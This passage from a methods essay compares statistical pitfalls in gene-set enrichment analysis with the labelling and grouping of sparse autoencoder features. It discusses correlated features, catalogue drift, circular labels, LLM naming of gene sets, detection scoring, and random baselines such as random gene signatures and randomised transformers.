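Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, explicitly makes the comparison with genomics and tries a remedy. The study tested the 512 most active of 32,768 features in a small language model for a link to the sentiment of film reviews (positive or negative). For each feature, Enkhbayar generated a "knockoff", an artificial variable that correlates with the other features in the same way but has no link of its own to sentiment. A feature counted as a finding only if it was clearly more useful than its knockoff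 for predicting sentiment. At a target false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed.

Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations is too strong. The method looks for features that add information beyond what the others provide, so it may reject both members of a near-duplicate pair even though each is related to the type of review. The guarantee on false findings also depends on approximating the activations with a normal distribution, which fits poorly when features are usually zero. The result is better evidence that correction is practical than that most features are meaningless.

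Automatic labels are free text rather than fixed entries like GO terms, so someone must decide whether "court rulings", "contract clauses" and "formal obligations" all count as "legal". A researcher who tries several definitions and reports the best one has run several tests, so a multiple-testing correction that counts only the reported test will be too weak.

Some tools label groups without using p-values. *ConceptViz* (2025) describes a browser that sorts features into 10, 30 or 90 groups and labels each group with the five words that most distinguish its members' automatic labels from those in other groups. This reduces the influence of words that are common everywhere, but every group gets five words, even if its members have nothing in common.

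### Counting the same evidence several times

The hypergeometric formula treats the members of a group as separate random draws, but genes with a shared function are often correlated, so they tend to enter a list together or not at all. Goeman and Bühlmann (2007), in *Analyzing gene expression data in terms of gene sets*, simulated how this correlation affects the test. They generated data on 10,000 genes, in 100 sets of 100, for two groups of ten people with no real difference between them. They then listed the genes that differed by chance and tested each set for enrichment in that list. The table shows the share of sets that were falsely significant.

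| Correlation within a set | Threshold of 5% | Threshold of 0.1% | Threshold of 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2% | 0.058% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 5.8% | 0.70% | 0.058% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 4.9% | 1.8% |
| 0.7 | 15% | 9.7% | 5.8% |

Correcting for the number of tests, which makes the threshold stricter, does not solve this problem. At a correlation of 0.5, making the threshold 50,000 times stricter reduces the false results only from 12% to 1.8%.

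In *Heading Down the Wrong Pathway*, Gatti, Barry and colleagues (2010) found the same problem in 202 real data sets. They repeatedly shuffled the samples' condition labels, so that no real differences between conditions remained. With a strict correction for multiple testing, at most 5% of the shuffles should have produced any significant GO group. In many data sets more than 50% did, and in some more than 80%. The excess variance of the test statistic grows with (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of genes in the set and ρ is their average correlation, so even a weak correlation matters in a large set. Calculating the p-values by shuffling samples, which keeps the correlations between genes intact, restored the intended error rate.

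Gatti and colleagues argue that correlation within a gene set is not evidence about a particular experiment, because the same sets are correlated in nearly every kind of experiment. They are replying to some biologists' argument that such correlation makes an enrichment result more plausible.

Near-duplicate features create the same problem in an extreme form. Suppose five of the six legal features in the example respond to the same contract clauses. If we count those five as one, the group has 46 features, of which 2 are legal. If legal features still make up 2% of the dictionary after we merge duplicates everywhere, the probability of getting 2 or more legal features by chance is about 0.23.

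How common near-duplicate features are depends on the dictionary and on how near-duplicates are defined. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026) reports the number of features whose Jaccard similarity to a close relative exceeded 0.5, which was about 1,700 for the image model CLIP and about 700 for DINO, another image model. It also notes that very similar features are hard to tell from truly redundant ones. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) instead counts features whose directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9, and reports that a change to the autoencoder's design more than halved their number in one setting.

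Near-duplicate features have already distorted another measurement. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) scores how consistent dictionaries are across separate training runs. Removing a penalty on similar features raised the score but also produced many more duplicates, and the score fell once the duplicates were removed. Nobody seems to have measured how duplicates affect enrichment tests for feature groups, but this would be easy to check by merging features above a similarity threshold, running the test, and repeating at other thresholds.

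Goeman and Bühlmann's more basic objection is that the urn model's p-value describes what would happen if we repeated the experiment with new genes in the same people, while a biologist wants to know what would happen with new people. Similarly, the p-value for "legal" describes a new draw of features, while the researcher probably wants to know about new documents.

*Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) shows how to run the test by sampling protein sequences instead of features. For each of 16,384 features in a protein model, the researchers counted how many sequences activated it in a set with some property and in a set without it, then compared the count with a random split of the sequences. Correlations between features do not distort any single test of this kind, although closely related proteins still would.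 The equivalent test for a feature group is whether documents that strongly activate the group are legal documents more often than other documents are. This test uses the documents' recorded types and needs no automatic labels.

### An uneven catalogue that keeps changing

An enrichment test can only find functions that the catalogue records. In *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology* (2018), Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues counted the annotations of human genes in the Gene Ontology, leaving out those assigned by computer without review. In 2015, 16% of protein-coding genes had 58% of the annotations, and about a third had none. Coverage has improved since then, but researchers still favour genes that already have many annotations.

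Tomczak and colleagues then tested gene lists from 104 disease analyses with yearly versions of GO from 2004 to 2015. For influenza, the same list of 967 genes gave 4 significant terms with the 2004 version, none of them related to immunity, and 112 with the 2015 version. Biologists had known since 1981 that the body responds to influenza with interferon-gamma, a signalling protein, but GO had no term for the response to this protein until 2008. In 2011 the term still had only 15 genes, 2 of them on the list. It had 87 genes in 2012 and became significant that year.

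Across all the diseases, the researchers measured the overlap between the terms found with older annotations and those found with the 2015 version. The median Jaccard similarity was at most 0.10 for annotations from before 2011. Earlier studies had found much more stable results. Tomczak and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the shorter periods those studies covered, at most about four years. One of those studies also treated closely related terms as similar, which the Jaccard measure does not. When a near-synonym replaces a term, the Jaccard similarity falls even though the biological interpretation has hardly changed, so the figure probably overstates the change in meaning.

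Annotations should be spread more evenly across features than across genes. A language model can label every feature in a dictionary, whether or not anyone has studied it, and usually gives each one a single description. The evidence behind these labels still varies in quality, because the label for a very rare feature may depend on only a handful of passages.

Revision could be a bigger problem for feature labels than for GO terms, because a new labelling model or prompt can replace every label in a dictionary at once, while GO curators change individual terms and archive the old versions. A study should record the labelling model, the prompt and the passages, and publish the members of each group so that others can repeat the count. To find out how much changing the model matters, a researcher could label the same features with two models and compare which groups count as "legal".

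### Functions that clustering cannot find

Judging a co-expression module by its annotations assumes that genes with the same annotation are usually expressed together. Montaner, Minguez and colleagues (2009), in *Gene set internal coherence in the context of functional profiling*, checked this with 3,034 human samples. For each GO group, they calculated the median correlation between its genes and compared it with the medians for random sets of genes of the same size. Only 32% of GO groups had medians above the 95th percentile of the random sets. For KEGG, a catalogue of biochemical pathways, the share was 57%.

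These shares are well above the 5% expected by chance, so the catalogues contain information about co-expression. Some of the other groups may also be coherent, because a small group needs a stronger correlation to stand out from random sets. But more specific GO terms were no more coherent than general ones, so choosing narrower terms would not solve the problem. Many groups were below the 50th percentile. Montaner and colleagues suggest that some genes in a group modulate the main function or provide alternatives to it, so they do not need to be active at the same time.

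A module may therefore be sound even if it has no enriched term, and a function may be active in the cells without ever appearing in the results. Ranking clustering methods by how many GO groups they recover would also be unfair, because no method could recover most of the incoherent groups from expression alone.

The same is probably true of features. Like the base64 features for letters and digits, all the "legal" features in a dictionary might co-activate only weakly, especially if a researcher counts token by token. To test this with Montaner and colleagues' calculation, a researcher could take every feature with a given label, compute the median phi between them, and compare it with the median for random sets of features with similar densities. A label whose features co-activate no more than the random sets could still be useful for groups based on direction.

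### Labels that come from the same activations

A match between a module and GO is informative because the two usually come from different experiments. Pavlidis and colleagues warn biologists against weakening this independence. Some researchers have reweighted their network data to fit GO better, or used GO as one of the data sources. The network then predicts GO annotations well partly because GO was used to build it.

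Automatic labels and co-activation groups both come from the passages on which the features are active, so the labels are not independent of the groups. Suppose one feature responds to dates and another to Latin phrases, and both are most active in court rulings. A language model that reads long extracts from the rulings may label both features "legal". An enrichment test would then support the name "legal" for their group, although neither feature represents anything about the law.

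One way to measure this effect is to form the groups on half the documents and write the labels from the other half. The features would no longer share passages, but they could still share a genre, since the date feature will also be active in other rulings. A stronger check is to repeat the test with labels based on the words each feature makes the model more likely to produce. For groups based on direction, however, these labels would be circular, because features with similar directions tend to promote similar words.

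For models of gene activity, researchers can use catalogues compiled independently of the model, as Kendiukhov did for Geneformer. But in *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) found that random directions in the activations of similar models matched GO and Reactome terms at least as often as trained features did. This is probably because these models represent related genes similarly, so almost any direction will pick out genes that share annotations.

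Kendiukhov found that only 14% of the features close to a main axis of variation in the model's activity matched a catalogue entry, compared with 52.5% of the rest. However, only 189 features were close to such an axis, and comparing the trained features with random directions is a more demanding test. If random directions match catalogue entries just as often, the matches are evidence that the model's activity reflects known biology, but they give no reason to prefer the trained features.

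## Can a language model name a group reliably?

Many biologists now give a list of genes to a language model and ask what the genes have in common, instead of looking for enriched terms in a catalogue. Interpretability researchers do the same with features. The tasks are similar enough for evidence from one field to bear on the other, but the models use different information. A model that names a gene set draws mostly on its training text about those genes, while a model that names a feature group usually works from passages on which the features are active, or from their automatic labels. In both cases it is easy to get a fluent name, but harder to find out whether the model would have produced an equally fluent one for a group with nothing in common.

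### Real, mixed and random gene sets

Hu, Alkhairy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of large language models for discovery of gene set function*, tested five language models, including GPT-4, on sets of genes from GO. They prompted each model for a short name, a supporting essay, and a confidence score from 0 to 1. A model with zero confidence had to answer "system of unrelated proteins" instead of giving a name.

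Two names can mean nearly the same thing without sharing a word, so the researchers scored each name by how close its meaning was to that of the official GO term, again from 0 to 1. For the term "response to X-ray", GPT-4 proposed "DNA damage response and repair", which scored 0.54. To interpret this, they compared GPT-4's name with all 11,943 biological process names in GO and found that the correct term was closer than 99% of them. They counted a name as a close match if the correct term was closer than 95% of the others, which is a fairly lenient standard because almost 600 wrong terms could still be closer. GPT-4 met this standard for 60% of the sets, and for another 13% it gave a broader version of the right concept.

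How the models handled bad gene sets matters more for feature groups. For each GO term, Hu and colleagues made a mixed set, with half its genes from the term and half chosen at random, and a fully random set. They also ran an ordinary enrichment test on each set.

| Gene set | GPT-4 | Enrichment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Medium or high confidence for 96% | Always found the correct term |
| Half real, half random | Lower confidence than for real sets | Nearly always found a significant term |
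| Random | No name for 87% | No significant term for 73% |

GPT-3.5 was about as good as GPT-4 at naming real sets but much worse at recognising random ones, and Llama 2's confidence did not fall significantly for bad sets. A good naming score is therefore weak evidence that a model will decline to name a meaningless set. All five models are now several generations old, so these percentages may not apply to current ones, but newer models also differ widely. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on microbes with invented names and allowed the answer "NA". The share of answers that treated the microbe as real ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. The small gpt-5-nano did best, slightly ahead of gpt-5.

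The result for mixed sets is harder to judge. Hu and colleagues describe the enrichment test as less conservative than GPT-4 because the test nearly always found a term. But if half the genes in a set share a function, that is usually far more than expected by chance, and reporting that function is correct. The best answer would name the function and list the genes that don't belong.

The researchers also gave 300 clusters from real experiments to GPT-4. It named 135 of them, while the enrichment test found a term for 229. Most of these names were not specific. When the researchers required a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.1 between the genes in the cluster and all the human genes associated with its name, only 42 of GPT-4's names and 33 of the enrichment terms remained.

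One of these clusters, with 16 genes, shows the weaknesses of both methods. The most significant enrichment term was "negative regulation of pancreatic juice secretion", because the cluster contained three of the five genes with that annotation. GPT-4 named the cluster after the regulation of cullin–RING ubiquitin ligases (CRLs), which mark proteins for destruction, and Hu and colleagues count all 16 genes as support for this name. Yet GPT-4 wrote in its essay that four of them, the WNK kinases, "do not directly interact with CRL complexes", and then connected them to the theme through another gene. Hu and colleagues accept that this connection is speculative for at least one of the four. Human reviewers could fully verify 88% of the 403 sentences they checked from essays like this one, but an essay can be accurate about each gene and still make a group look more unified than it is.

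### Checking the name against databases

*GeneAgent* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that checks GPT-4's first answer. The system breaks the answer into claims, looks up the genes in 18 databases, marks each claim as supported, partially supported or refuted, and revises the name. To keep the evaluation fair, the researchers blocked access to the database the test sets came from.

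Across 1,106 gene sets, the revised names were closer to the official ones than GPT-4's unchecked names, but the average gain was modest. Average similarity rose from 0.689 to 0.705 for GO sets and from 0.708 to 0.761 for clusters of cancer proteins. The number of names with a similarity above 0.9 increased from 104 to 170. Human reviewers judged 92% of 132 checking decisions correct. These results all come from real gene sets, so they do not show whether the checks would help a model reject a random one. Wang and colleagues point out that the test sets were released after GPT-4's training data ended. For GO, this is weak protection against memorised answers, because most GO terms existed before then.

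Later systems mostly aim to propose names closer to the official one. The models in *BRAINCELL-AID* (2025), fine-tuned on more than 7,000 annotated gene sets, scored 14% higher than GeneAgent on ROUGE-1, which measures how many words of the official name appear in the proposed one. Word overlap is a crude measure of correctness. For example, "DNA damage response and repair" contains only one of the three words in "response to X-ray". *Gene-R1* (2025) therefore adds a score for similarity of meaning, averaged over three text encoders. Neither measure rewards a model for declining to answer.

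In *An embedding-based framework enables statistical testing of gene-set function hypotheses*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026) replace the model's stated confidence with a statistical test. They convert written descriptions of genes and functions into vectors, measure how close the genes are to the proposed function, and test whether the association is significant. With the two best encoders, the method recognised 95% to 98% of true associations but rejected only 73% to 84% of false ones. They report that it separated meaningful names from noise better than confidence scores or conventional enrichment did.

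The same calculation would be much weaker for features. Descriptions of genes summarise published experiments, but most features are described only by their automatic labels, so the test would compare one text written by a language model with others also written by a language model.

### How detection scoring tests a label

Detection scoring tests an automatic label on text that was not used to write it. A language model reads the label and a set of passages, then predicts which passages activate the feature. If the label is good, the predictions should match the feature's actual activity.

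Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, used this procedure for features of Pythia, a family of open language models, with exam questions as the passages. The labelling model read the ten questions that activated a feature most strongly. It then judged five other questions that activated the feature and five that did not. The researchers summarised the result as

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

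and kept features with a score above 0.9. With only ten questions, two results meet this standard: a perfect score, and one false alarm with no misses, which gives 10/11, or 0.91. The test is easy to pass by luck. A label that fits every active question, but also 40% of the silent ones, would have at most one false alarm about a third of the time.

The label "Natural Phenomena and Processes" passed with a score of 0.91, though it could describe much of science. Sawmya and colleagues also used the average F1 to choose the size of the dictionary and the number of features active on each question. If broad labels score too high, this may affect which features the dictionary contains as well as how they are labelled.

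Random negatives favour broad labels because most random passages have nothing to do with the feature. Suppose a feature is active on passages about copyright disputes. The table compares two labels for this feature on 50 passages that activate it, 50 random passages that do not, and 50 near misses (legal passages on other subjects, such as tenancy or tax). The numbers are invented.

| Label | Active passages it fits | Random passages it fits | Near misses it fits | Accuracy with random negatives | Accuracy with near misses |
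|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Legal text" | 50 | 1 | 48 | 99% | 52% |
| "Copyright disputes" | 46 | 0 | 4 | 96% | 92% |

The broad label scores best when the negatives are random, but does hardly better than guessing when they are near misses. In practice, if the feature is active on 1,000 passages in a corpus of a million, and 20,000 passages are legal, a researcher who searched for "legal text" would find the feature active on only 5% of the results.

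The choice of active passages also affects the label. If the labelling model is given only the passages that activate a feature most strongly, its label may miss what the feature does at lower activations. Jiang and colleagues instead write labels from ten random phrases that activate the feature and ten that don't. This covers weaker activations, but random phrases that don't activate the feature still don't help the model choose "copyright disputes" over "legal text".

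### Choosing how broad a group's name should be

Choosing how general a name should be is harder for a group, because its members may share a theme at several levels. Language models often choose names for gene sets that are too general. In 402 cases, GeneAgent's name had a similarity of 0.7 to 0.9 with the official GO term, and in 303 of these it was closer to one of the term's broader parents. Names can also be too specific. GeneAgent named one set of 49 genes "cytosolic ribosome", which fitted only 13 of them and left out the genes for mitochondrial ribosomes.

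The Jaccard measure that Hu and colleagues used for gene clusters can penalise both errors. For features, a researcher would rate a name against every feature in the dictionary, or a large sample of it, and compare the matches with the members of the group. Here are three possible names for an invented group of 20 features:

| Name | Members it fits | Features outside the group it fits | Jaccard similarity |
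|---|---|---|---|
| "Programming" | 18 | 982 | 0.02 |
| "Error handling in Python" | 15 | 5 | 0.60 |
| "The Python keyword *except*" | 3 | 0 | 0.15 |

The middle name is the best of the three even though it leaves out five members. A researcher should report those five rather than broaden the name to cover them. MozzareLLM, a naming tool within the genetic screening software *Brieflow*, does something similar for genes. It prompts the model to express high confidence only if more than 70% of the genes fit the proposed pathway, and to report no coherent pathway if fewer than 30% do. The model also sorts the genes into established members of the pathway, poorly studied genes, and genes known for other roles, so a reader can see which ones might not belong. But the 70% rule counts only how many members fit, so a broad name like "programming" would pass more easily than "error handling in Python".

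### When the labels have already formed the group

Some researchers group features by the similarity of their automatic labels. The labels then cannot serve as evidence that the group is coherent. Suppose a researcher clusters 5,000 labels by meaning, and a language model rates how well the labels in each cluster share a theme. These ratings measure how well the algorithm clusters phrases. If we shuffled the labels among the features at random and repeated the procedure, we would get the same clusters of labels and the same ratings, even though nearly every feature would have the wrong label.

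Sawmya and colleagues selected features for each school subject by comparing the features' labels with the subject's name. "Natural Phenomena and Processes" ranked first for biology and third for chemistry, and "Comparative Analysis" ranked second for history. They then tracked each subject's features through training and concluded that knowledge of physics and law appears earlier than knowledge of biology and history. Since the selection depended on the wording of the labels, part of the difference in timing could come from how the model labelled the features. Each exam question has a recorded subject, so a more direct check would be to count how many of the questions that activate each "biology" feature are biology questions.

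*HypoGeneAgent* (Yuan, Ge and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to decide how finely to divide cells into clusters. For each cluster, the model proposes five possible functions. A division scores higher when the five proposals for each cluster resemble one another and when the top proposals for different clusters differ. Yuan and colleagues interpret agreement among the five as a sign that the cluster is coherent. But all five come from one model answering one prompt, so a model that rephrases its first idea will produce high agreement for almost any cluster. There is some outside evidence for the method, since in a preliminary test the division it chose matched known pathways better than those chosen by two standard measures.

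Labels are safer when they are used to search and the results are tested separately on text. When Jiang and colleagues looked for surprising correlations, they used labels to discard obvious pairs, such as "dog" and "pet". For the remaining pairs, a language model read a sample of the texts and recorded where each property actually occurred. They then recalculated the correlation from those records, a test that shuffled labels would fail.

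Another option is to form the groups without labels. *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression* describes each feature by the contexts in which it is most active, weighted by activation strength. It then measures how much one feature's contexts would have to change to match another's. The study reports that this method distinguished several digit-addition features that comparisons by a language model did not. A language model can then name the groups, and the researcher can test the names on new text.

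### Grouping and naming in one step

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, asked a language model to group features and name the groups in a single step, then tested the names in several ways. They wanted to know how a model's behaviour changed as they trained it to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. They ran transcripts of the games through another model with a sparse autoencoder and selected features whose activity changed as the first model trained. A language model labelled each feature, rated how interesting it was, and grouped the more interesting ones that had similar explanations. One group consisted of four features for imperial language and royal titles, which became more active as the Diplomacy model began to write like Napoleon.

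Three developers of the game environment judged the descriptions without knowing which method had produced them. They would have wanted to explore 85% of the group descriptions further, compared with 63% of the descriptions of single features. The figure was 90% for a third method, which used no features and had language models summarise the transcripts.

The next test measured whether a description helps a reader tell early training from late training. A language model saw two short extracts, one from each stage, and guessed which was later, first without the description and then with it. The description significantly improved the guesses for 26 of 29 groups and 9 of 20 single features. It did so for only 3 of 14 summaries, even though the experts had liked the summaries best.

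The figure for groups, about 90%, comes from an easy version of the test, in which one extract always came from text that activated the feature or group and the other was random. If the description is that imperial language increases with training, and one extract is full of "Your Majesty", the answer is obvious. A high score therefore shows that the description fits the active text better than random text, but not that the features belong together or that no narrower description would fit better.

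Yan and colleagues then repeated the task with 32 human volunteers, who gave 277 responses for 18 descriptions. Accuracy improved for 7 of the 12 groups in the test and for 1 of the 6 summaries. Even if the descriptions had no effect, accuracy would be expected to improve for about half of the groups by chance, so 7 out of 12 is weak evidence. Some gains were large, such as 52 percentage points for a group about spheres of influence and 35 points for imperial role-play, but each description had only about 15 responses, and these were the best of 18 results. A description of diplomacy in foreign languages reduced accuracy by 28 points, partly because several pairs of extracts contained no foreign language.

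Yan and colleagues conclude that descriptions that seem helpful can harm a reader's understanding. Their results support this as a warning, but the human study is too small to show which descriptions do harm. Yan and colleagues also suggest that longer extracts would have helped, especially for the summaries, which describe behaviour over a whole game.

In another experiment, Yan and colleagues added ten behaviours from the groups to an untrained player's instructions, and its average score over ten games rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The control player received no extra advice, so the experiment shows that the ten descriptions together contained useful advice. It does not show that the groups or their names were accurate.

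### What activates a feature and what it does

Even a label that passes detection scoring on near misses only describes when a feature is active. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, study the other half of the question using only the weights of the model and its autoencoder, without running any text. Besides the direction **d** that it adds to the model's activity, a feature has a second direction, **e**, which the autoencoder uses to decide whether the feature is active. For each token t in the vocabulary, they calculate

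input score = **e** · **w**ₜ

output score = N(**d**) · **u**ₜ

where **w**ₜ is the vector with which the model represents t when reading it, **u**ₜ is the vector with which it predicts t, and N is the model's final normalisation step. A high input score means that the token tends to switch the feature on, and a high output score means that the feature makes the token more likely to come next. One feature in Gemma 2 9B, for example, promotes "freezer", "ice" and "frozen".

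Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens have similar spellings and similar vectors, and if a few tokens stand out clearly from the rest. On average, about a quarter of the features in two Gemma models qualify by their output score. This share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng chose, so the other three-quarters may still have meaning. The pattern across layers is more informative. In Llama 3.1 8B, early features mostly recognise tokens and late features mostly predict them. Almost no early feature qualifies by its output score, but many do by their input score. In the last layer, more than half qualify by their output score and almost none by their input score.

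To check these calculations, the researchers set 100 semantic features per layer to zero, each on the passage that activated it most. In 88% to 100% of cases, this changed the score of the predicted token more than removing a comparable non-semantic feature did. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1 units for semantic features and 0.02 to 0.13 for non-semantic ones. This result partly follows from the method, because the output score directly estimates that change. However, later layers could have cancelled the effect, and they mostly did not.

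Other features affect which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. Liu and Deng identified such features from the weights, and removing them typically changed the targeted attention at least nine times as much as removing matched features did. These features may not promote any recognisable word. A language model given only the passages that activate them will probably describe a topic, which leaves out their effect on attention.

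A sensible precaution is to give a group separate names for when it is active ("active on legal text") and what it does to the output ("promotes the names of courts"). The second name needs evidence from output scores or ablation, and a researcher who relies on the first to steer the model may get an unexpected result. A group without clear output scores may still have an important effect, because these scores capture only the direct path to the next token, and the attention measure covers only the following layer.

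### A test for models that name feature groups

The gene studies suggest a test that an interpretability researcher could run before trusting the names a model gives to feature groups. The researcher mixes the real groups with random sets of the same size and similar activation densities, then shows the model passages instead of labels. The prompt must allow the answer "no common theme" without suggesting that it is rare. No published study of feature groups seems to combine all these steps.

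How far to trust the names then depends on both the refusal rate and how many of the real groups are coherent. Suppose a model names 96% of coherent groups and 13% of incoherent ones, roughly GPT-4's rates on gene sets. If half of 100 groups are coherent, it names about 55, and 88% of those are coherent. If only ten are coherent, it names about 21, and fewer than half of those are coherent. Incoherent real clusters are also likely to be harder to reject than random sets, because their members may share a genre or a common word.

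To test for this harder case, the researcher replaces a tenth, a quarter or half of a group's members with outsiders, which are features that are active in the same type of text but have a different meaning. The model then names the group and lists the members that don't fit. If it finds four of five outsiders in a group of 20 and wrongly rejects one of the 15 original members, its list is useful. If it gives the same confident name however many members the researcher replaces, the name probably describes the type of text. Some original members may not fit either, so a person should read the passages for those the model rejects.

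The researcher then tests the remaining names by detection scoring on new documents. At least half of the passages that don't activate the group should be near misses, such as passages from the same domain or passages that activate a neighbouring group. The researcher should choose these from the text and the activations, without using the name being tested. It also helps to score a broader and a narrower alternative to each name on the same passages. If "legal text" scores as well as "copyright disputes" even on near misses, the evidence doesn't justify the narrower name.

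## Would a random group have looked just as good?

A feature group can have a fitting name and a tiny p-value and still be no better than a group assembled at random. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the observed one if the null were true. A small p-value is a reason to reject that null, but other uninteresting explanations may remain. The groups that Li and colleagues compared agreed far better than shuffled groups did, which ruled out chance but few other explanations. An especially clear example is a 2011 study which showed that most random sets of genes predict how long breast cancer patients live.

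### Random genes and breast cancer

Cancer researchers often study a process, such as wound healing, in animals or cultured cells. They compile a "signature", a list of the genes whose expression changes with the process. Then they check whether the signature predicts survival in patients. If it does, they take this as evidence that the process matters in human cancer. The usual null hypothesis is that the signature has no relationship with survival.

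Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer*, tried this test on three signatures with no obvious link to cancer. One came from the blood cells of people who had laughed after a meal, one from skin cells at different places on the body, and one from the brains of mice that had suffered "social defeat". For each signature, they calculated the first principal component of its genes' expression in tumours from 295 patients, split the patients at the median, and compared the survival of the two halves. All three signatures predicted survival.

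They then tested 1,890 gene sets from MSigDB, a database of published signatures and pathways, and 67% predicted survival at p < 0.05. Because many of these sets come from cancer research, they also replaced each set with the same number of random genes. Of the random sets, 77% predicted survival at p < 0.05 and 30% at p < 0.00001. More than 90% of random sets with over 100 genes were significant, compared with 26% of single genes.

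Finally, they compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random gene sets of the same size. Forty-two of the 47 predicted survival by the usual test, but only 18 did better than 95% of their random sets, and 11 did worse than the median random set.

The main reason is proliferation, the rate at which tumour cells divide, which doctors have long used to predict the outcome of breast cancer. Venet and colleagues identified the 131 genes whose expression most closely tracks that of *PCNA*, a gene involved in copying DNA, across 36 healthy tissues. They used the median expression of these genes in each tumour as its proliferation score. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes correlated with this score, so a random set of reasonable size will almost always reflect proliferation.

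When the researchers subtracted the part of each gene's expression that the score predicted, most of the signatures' predictive power disappeared. This loss did not occur when they shuffled the scores among patients before the subtraction, so the procedure had not simply damaged the data. Removing known cell-division genes from a signature did not remove the signal, because the remaining genes still carried it.

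Venet and colleagues stress that they did not show that proliferation drives breast cancer, and that a signature can be useful in the clinic without revealing a mechanism. They object to the null hypothesis used to test signatures, which should be that a signature predicts survival no better than random genes do.

### Replies from cancer research

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer*, which defends one such signature, raises three objections. The first is that the three unrelated signatures had weak effects, with hazard ratios of 1.8 to 2.4. (The hazard ratio compares death rates between the two halves of the patients.) This is a fair point about those three, since the median hazard ratio for the 47 published signatures was 3.8. But it does not explain why most of the 47 failed to clearly beat random sets of the same size.

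The second objection is that a real signature predicts which patients will do worse, while the test counted a difference in either direction. Requiring the right direction would roughly halve the number of random successes, but it would also halve the number expected by chance, so the excess would remain.

The third objection is that a real signature should work in several groups of patients. Venet and colleagues tested the three unrelated signatures in only one group, but they repeated the main comparison in a second, where only 29% of the published signatures beat 95% of random sets. Replication may be better at ruling out random signatures in other cancers. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* reports a search through more than 5 million random signatures. Of these, 1,138 predicted the outcome in each of three patient groups, but none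 of the 1,138 did so in a fourth.

*Association between expression of random gene sets and survival is evident* (Shimoni, 2018) extended the test to 34 cancer data sets, using 5,000 random sets of 64 genes for each. Random genes predicted survival more often than chance in 17 data sets, about as often in 10, and less often in 7. Subtracting a proliferation score removed the excess in only 2 of the 17. In breast cancer, the share of random sets significantly associated with survival fell only from 21% to 14% after the subtraction.

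Shimoni suggests that many data sets mix different kinds of tumour. If the kinds differ in both survival and the expression of many genes, almost any gene set will separate them. This is much like the composition effect, with kinds of tumour in place of cell types. In the most extreme case, a data set combined two types of brain tumour with very different prognoses, and 99% of random gene sets predicted survival. When Shimoni divided the biased data sets into 106 clusters of similar tumours, the bias disappeared in 65 of them. It also disappeared in 32 random subsets of the same sizes, so part of the improvement came from having fewer patients.

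Proliferation may therefore not be the general cause, but the case for comparing signatures with random genes is stronger than it was in 2011.

### Features of untrained models

The closest experiment on features tests whether a model has to learn anything before its features look interpretable. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on five versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. (A transformer is the type of network behind nearly all current language models.) The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors that represent each token when the model reads it.

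| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Noise with the mean and variance of each learned weight matrix |
| Fully randomised | Noise with the learned mean and variance | The same kind of noise |
| Before training | The model's own starting values | The model's own starting values |
| Control | New noise each time a token appears | Learned |

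The text, the architecture, the autoencoder's settings and the labelling procedure were the same throughout. A language model labelled 100 features from each autoencoder. It then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones where the feature was active. In the largest model, the AUCs for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control's AUC was close to chance.

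The control shows that the test can fail. It also suggests that the randomised models do better because a given word always enters the network as the same vector, which is not true in the control. A random network largely preserves this consistency, so an autoencoder can still find a direction for each common word. The examples fit this explanation. Features from the randomised models were active on "papers", "trainers", "small" or "tasks". One was active on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Tony Stark" and the name of a lighting company, and its automatic label described nouns for people or entities with authority over something.

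To measure the difference, the researchers calculated how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log pₜ

Here pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t in the passages that activate the feature most strongly. H is zero for a feature that responds to a single token. H rose from layer to layer in the trained models but tended to stay low in the randomised ones. In the randomised models, features with a higher H tended to have worse labels. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and still had accurate labels.

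An average label score cannot show that a model has learned anything if a random network can match it. This is true even if the two networks' features are very different. Labels for single-word features are easy to get right, so similar averages can hide a large difference in content. The data support this, and Heap and colleagues say that autoencoders may well capture more from trained models. Bricken and colleagues had also found that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and the gap between trained and random models was clearer in the smallest Pythia model than in the largest.

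### Randomising part of the autoencoder

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues kept the trained model and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. In one version, they set each feature's direction **d** at random and kept it fixed. In a "soft-frozen" version, **d** started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point. In a third, they randomised and fixed the directions that determine when each feature is active.

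The soft-frozen version nearly matched ordinary autoencoders. Its labels predicted activity with about 0.87 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for ordinary autoencoders. It did about as well as they did (0.73 against 0.72) on a test that changes one fact about a subject, such as a city's country, while leaving others alone. The stricter versions scored only about 0.6 on that test. When the researchers fixed what activates each feature, only about 30% of features had a label accuracy above 0.7.

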